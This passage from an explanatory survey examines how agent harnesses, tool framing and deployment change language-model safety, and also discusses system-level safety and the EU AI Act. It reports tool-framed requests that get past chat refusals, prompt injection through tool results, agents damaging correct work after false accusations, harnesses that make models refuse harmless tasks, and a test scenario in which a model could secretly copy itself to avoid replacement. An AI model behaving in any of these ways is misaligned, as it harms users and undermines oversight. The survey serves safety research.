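D = (requests refused in chat whose tool version led to an unsafe call) / (requests refused in chat).

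For example, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. It made unsafe calls on the tool versions of about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 52 percent. The table gives the results for all five open models.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Conditioned divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
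| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. A chat refusal rate therefore poorly predicts the number of unsafe calls. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

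Conditioned divergence counts only losses of safety, so it leaves out requests that a model helps with in chat but handles safely with tools. Mistral, Gemma and Command R each failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests in chat than they answered with unsafe tool calls. This doesn't mean they are safer with tools, since the two rates measure different outcomes, but it does mean that conditioned divergence can't be read as a net loss of safety.

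The two versions of a request also differed in wording. The chat version didn't mention tools, while the tool version asked for specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. That would require testing both wordings with and without tools. Cartagena and Teixeira provide some indirect evidence. They compared requests that named a tool with requests that only stated a goal, and found a significant difference for just one of their six models, GPT-5.2, at 10 points.

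*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a conference paper, has the same limitation but covers better-known models. It uses 1,040 pairs of harmful requests, with one request in each pair in ordinary form and the other in the form of tool operations. With the tool form, refusal rates fell from 85.2 to 45.0 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 76.9 to 46.3 percent for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7 to 69.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

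Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, using a direction in their activations that earlier research had associated with refusal. In four of the five models, activity along this direction was weaker for the tool version of a request. Weaker activity also predicted unsafe calls. When a request that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that didn't, activity was lower for the unsafe one 76 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model.

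The researchers then restored the activity to its level in chat. This prevented 90 percent of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13 to 34 percent in the other models, usually because the model made no call rather than a safer one. Stronger interventions prevented nearly all unsafe calls but also stopped much of the harmless tool use or made the output incoherent. The refusal direction is therefore only part of the explanation, and seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

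### The format of tool descriptions

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the user's requests the same in the chat and agent settings so that differences in their wording would not affect the comparison. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot, but only 3 percent after the researchers added an agent's role, instructions and tool descriptions.

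They added these parts one at a time and measured how well activity along the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Llama scored 0.927 in chat, 0.933 with the role, 0.891 after the instructions were added and 0.740 after the tool descriptions were added too. A long chat prompt without tools scored 0.916, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

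Harnesses usually describe tools in JSON, with nested fields for each tool's name, purpose and inputs. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions as plain text, Llama's score rose to 0.885. When they kept the JSON format but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, the score was only 0.776. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. The format of the descriptions therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that training may lead models to associate the JSON format with taking action.

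They used this finding to design SafeKeep, a safety check that doesn't change the model's weights. Before an agent acts, the same model reads the request along with plain-text tool descriptions and judges whether it would be safe to carry out. If the model judges it unsafe, the harness blocks the tools and starts a refusal. Otherwise, the agent continues with the usual JSON descriptions.

SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8 to 70.6 percent across four models. The same check with JSON descriptions raised it to only 45.0 percent, so the plain-text format accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement. The exception was GPT-5.4-mini, which refused more harmful requests with JSON but was more accurate across harmful and harmless requests combined with plain text.

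### An explicit option to refuse

The MOSAIC harness lets an agent refuse by calling a special tool that ends an unsafe task. The model can also write out a safety check before each tool call. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) compared MOSAIC with an ordinary tool-using harness. They could not retrain GPT-4o or GPT-5, so any change in those models' behaviour came from the harness.

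| Measure | GPT-4o, ordinary harness | GPT-4o, MOSAIC | GPT-5, ordinary harness | GPT-5, MOSAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful tasks refused | 0% | 92% | 0% | 91% |
| Harm score (0 to 1) | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% | 19% | 0% | 24% |

Refusals rose more than safety improved, particularly for GPT-5. In the ordinary harness, GPT-5 refused nothing but already had a low harm score, so many of the new refusals must have replaced attempts that did little measured harm. GPT-4o improved more, and MOSAIC also reduced the success rate of malicious instructions hidden in that model's tool results from 67 to 27 percent. But MOSAIC made both models refuse roughly a fifth to a quarter of harmless tasks.

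### Why the effects differ so much

The effects range from less than 1 point to 70 points partly because the experiments compare different things.

| Source | What stayed the same | What counted as a failure | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gringras | The original question | Mostly wrong multiple-choice answers | Average score down 0.8 to 7.3 points |
| Lee and colleagues | The request | A harmful answer in any of three attempts | From 2 points down to 70 points up, for undisguised requests |
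| Gupta and colleagues | The purpose of the request, but not its wording | An unsafe call after a refusal in chat | 10 to 52% of refused requests |
| Pan and colleagues | The request | No refusal | Refusals down from 58% to 3% in one model |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The task, in two harnesses | No refusal of a harmful task | Refusals up from 0% to over 90% |

Gringras's small averages are therefore compatible with the large losses in science agents. A harness that adds a calculator to a quiz is unlikely to change the model's behavior much, whereas a research harness supplies a new role, specialist instructions and scientific tools. The experiments that tested several models also show that the same harness can affect them very differently. For example, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's failure rate by 70 points and left GPT-6-Luna's unchanged.

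Comparisons of complete agent products show the same thing. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of an error. Grok-4.5's damage rate rose from 27.3 percent in Claude Code to 43.1 percent in OpenCode, another programming harness. MiniMax-M3 did less damage in the other harnesses than in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-Sol's rate stayed between 47.9 and 49.9 percent in all four harnesses.

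An agent can also have similar average success rates in two harnesses but fail on different tasks. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model completed 75 of 570 tasks only in the Qwen Code harness and 59 others only in the Inspect harness. The results therefore differed on 23.5 percent of the tasks, although the overall success rates were less than 3 points apart. On one group of tasks, GLM failed about equally often in two harnesses, but it mostly acted too early in one and often didn't act at all in the other. These were tests of competence, but an agent that deletes a file too soon also poses very different risks from one that never deletes it.

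The choice of model still matters. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognize when they shouldn't act. Moving four models to a different harness changed their accuracy by up to 13 points on tasks where they should have held back and by up to 17 points on tasks where they should have acted, in no consistent direction. But within one harness, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly held back 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 43.0 to 62.1 percent for six open models.

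Training may explain why models react differently to the same harness. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) shows mathematically that a model trained in one harness learns preferences among actions that suit that harness. A poor result in a new harness can therefore mean that the harness is bad or that the model isn't used to it. In Mu's experiments, some harnesses looked worse than the original at first, but their best possible performance was higher. After further training in each of these, the model outperformed the original agent.

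Mu measured task success. Training for safety inside a harness has had mixed results. When Agarwal and colleagues trained open models in MOSAIC, Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4's refusals of harmless tasks fell from 43 to 19 percent, but its refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94 to 88 percent.

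## Whether safety belongs to a component or to the whole system

If a model refuses a request in chat but carries it out in a harness, the question of whether the model is safe may have no answer. Some engineers and computer scientists think only whole systems are safe or unsafe.

### The argument from context

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts of a system interact and no single part has it. Nobody can tell whether a power plant is safe by examining one valve, because the plant's safety depends on what the valve connects and when it has to open.

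An accident can also happen when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs had behaved normally, and the software met its written requirements, which didn't mention the false signal.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) apply similar reasoning to the misuse of language models. A phishing email tries to get someone to open a malicious link or attachment, but its text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. Someone can ask a model to write that text without showing it the linked page. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails.

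The argument, in short, is that harm depends on context and a component doesn't determine its context, so no component is safe in itself.

The claim that harm depends on context has exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. They originally listed intimate images made without consent too, but removed that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine from a request whether the person depicted consented. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias.

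The claim that a component doesn't determine its context is weaker for agents than it was for the chat models of 2024, because an agent that builds a fake login page and then sends the email has seen both. A criminal can still divide the work between separate sessions or models. Some components can also restrict their context, as a Rust library does when the compiler rejects a program that calls it with the wrong types.

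Even if both claims were always true, they would show only that no component can rule out harm in every context. A component could still have narrower guarantees that hold wherever people use it.

### The case for component guarantees

Type soundness is a guarantee of this kind. A type system is sound if a program that passes the type checker never attempts an operation the types forbid, such as dividing a number by text. The usual proof shows that a well-typed program that hasn't finished can always take another step and is still well-typed afterwards, so it never gets stuck on a forbidden operation.

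The proof covers every program the checker accepts, so a function keeps this guarantee wherever a well-typed program calls it. Robust preservation extends the same idea to compiled code linked with hostile code. Neither guarantee prevents phishing, since a well-typed program can still send phishing emails.

Guarantees about components also make large systems possible to check. A system of ten components with 1,000 possible states each can have up to 10^30 states. Checking the components separately means examining 10,000 states, plus the assumptions that connect the components.

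A comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the example of a metal rod in a car. The rod is equally strong whether or not a safety standard for such rods exists, so the car is equally safe. But without the standard, the carmaker would have much less reason to trust the rod, so using it would be unwise.

The only safeguards in openly released weights are those that training put there, and further training can weaken them. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help.

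The dispute is mostly about where to put the effort, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call safety training useless. They favour defences at the point of attack, such as email scanners, which work equally well no matter who runs the model. But when a user runs a model on their own laptop, no scanner checks its answers to them, so a refusal may be the only protection against a harmful answer.

The whole system can also make a component's behaviour almost irrelevant. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, a blog post, describes an app whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". The app can do very little harm, however capable the model inside it, because an engineer restricted its outputs.

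### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers can combine the two views by writing down what each component needs from the others. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that component M guarantees G in any surroundings where assumption A holds. If component N guarantees A without any assumptions of its own, then N and M together guarantee G:

if ⟨true⟩ N ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩, then ⟨true⟩ N and M ⟨G⟩.

Suppose a bank's chat assistant must never show a customer a full 16-digit card number. A filter is guaranteed to block every message containing such a number, as long as no message is longer than 4,000 characters. The program that sends the messages guarantees that each one stays within that limit and goes through the filter. Together, they guarantee that no message with a full card number gets through.

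The bank concludes that customers will never see a full card number, but this depends on an unwritten assumption that the sending program never cuts inside a row of digits. The program cuts long answers into pieces to keep to the limit. If a cut falls in the middle of a card number, each piece contains only eight digits and passes the filter. The customer's screen then displays the pieces one after the other, so the full number appears even though both components have met their written guarantees. The bank could fix this by making the assumption a written rule for the sending program, but someone would first have to notice that the filter depends on it.

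Components' guarantees can also depend on each other. Suppose programs X and Y each start by outputting 0 and then repeat the other's last output. Each guarantees that it won't output 1 as long as the other hasn't done so. Neither can be the first to output 1, so neither ever will, and the circular reasoning is valid. Circular reasoning can fail for liveness properties. If each program guarantees only that it will eventually output 1 provided the other does, both can output 0 forever. Engineers can therefore use mutual assumptions about what each component has done so far to establish safety properties in the formal sense, but they need a further argument for liveness.

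Assumptions about AI components are harder to write down, because they often concern the statistics of the inputs. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk.

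The first vendor then releases a routine update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The "high-risk" group is now somewhat different from the one on which the second vendor tested its alarm. The alarm may therefore work less well, although nobody has changed it and the update itself was an improvement.

### From a model's answers to an agent's conduct

A safety test of a model is evidence about one component, but developers and their customers may use it to judge an agent built on that model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize this use of tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. They call the assumption that the answers carry over to the model's behaviour inside an agent harness "scaffold-generalization", and examine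 it in four respects.

A model answering a questionnaire sees different inputs from a model acting as an agent. In the example questionnaire, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it would. An agent might instead see messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, some files and an email that mentions the new model. It would have to work out the situation itself, and nobody would have suggested making a copy.

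The outputs differ because a questionnaire usually offers a few answers, whereas an agent may be able to do anything a person can do with a keyboard and mouse. An agent can also build a harmful plan from steps that look harmless one at a time. The interaction is longer because an agent sees the result of each action and adapts. The harness also changes the internal processing by prompting the model to plan and giving it a memory, so earlier events can influence its later actions.

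Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence about both safety and ability. In one safety experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. In an experiment on ability, a simple harness raised a model's success rate at a number puzzle from about 7 to 74 percent. That result shows that a harness can change what a model is able to do, but not that it changes what the model tends to do when it could cause harm. The researchers describe their case as preliminary and the question as open.

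A defender of questionnaires could reply that a test doesn't have to resemble the behaviour it predicts. A personality questionnaire is useful if people who score high on extraversion also tend to be outgoing at parties. In the same way, a cheap questionnaire would be worth having if models that did badly on it also tended to do badly as agents. Testing agents directly doesn't remove the problem of prediction either, because results from one harness may not carry over to another.

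This reply is good in principle but depends on a correlation that someone has to demonstrate. The harness experiments are not encouraging, since two models with nearly equal refusal rates in chat differed widely in how often they made unsafe tool calls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest training models to have a known dangerous tendency and checking whether a test detects it across different harnesses and situations. They also accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

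### Who should check again

Whoever makes a change is usually the first to know that an old guarantee may no longer apply, and often has the best access to the changed version.

| Who | Changes they control | What they can best check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Library author | The library's code | Whether the documentation states every assumption |
| Binding author | Declarations and conversions | Whether they match the library on each platform |
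| Host | Precision, engine and filters | How often the served copy refuses |
| Deployer | Prompts, tools and purpose | What the agent does in its own harness |

The original author still has to state the assumptions, because the others can't check what they don't know about. Deployers are in the weakest position, since a host can change the model without telling them.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the least-cost avoider principle, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. By the same reasoning, a host that quantizes a model should repeat the refusal tests, because testing once costs less than having every customer test separately.

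### The EU's rule on modified models

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes components from systems. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model is an essential component of an AI system but needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply since 2 August 2026.

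Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

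The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Quantization usually involves little or no training, so a company that quantizes someone else's model would not normally become its provider. A collapse in refusals is arguably a significant change in systemic risk, but a criterion based on computation would not capture it. If the original provider makes the quantized copy, it counts as the same model under the guidelines, and the provider's existing duties still apply.

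Wrapping a model in prompts, tools or a harness doesn't count as modifying it under this criterion either, because it involves no training. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It lists quantization among the alterations that affect a model's behaviour, and prompts and tools among those that leave the model itself unchanged. The Commission's research centre published the study, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

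They propose treating an altered model as new if its abilities have changed enough, as measured by

d = Σ |o_i − a_i|,

where o_i and a_i are the original's and the altered model's scores for ability i. By this measure, a copy that was as capable as the original but had stopped refusing harmful requests would have a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave the measurement of tendencies to future work.

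However, a wrapper can create duties under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a company uses a general-purpose system through its API to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool's purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't altered the model. These rules will apply to recruitment from 2 December 2027. CERRE finds it less clear who would be responsible if an agent began ranking applicants when nobody had deployed it to do so. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

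Under the Act, moving a high-risk system to a new deployment target may require a new assessment. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. No comparable rule covers moving a general-purpose model to a different engine or a lower precision.

Providers of general-purpose models must tell developers who build on those models about their capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Anyone can quantize these models, and someone who makes a 4-bit copy may have no duty under the model rules to repeat the safety tests and no right to a document that explains the conditions of the original tests.
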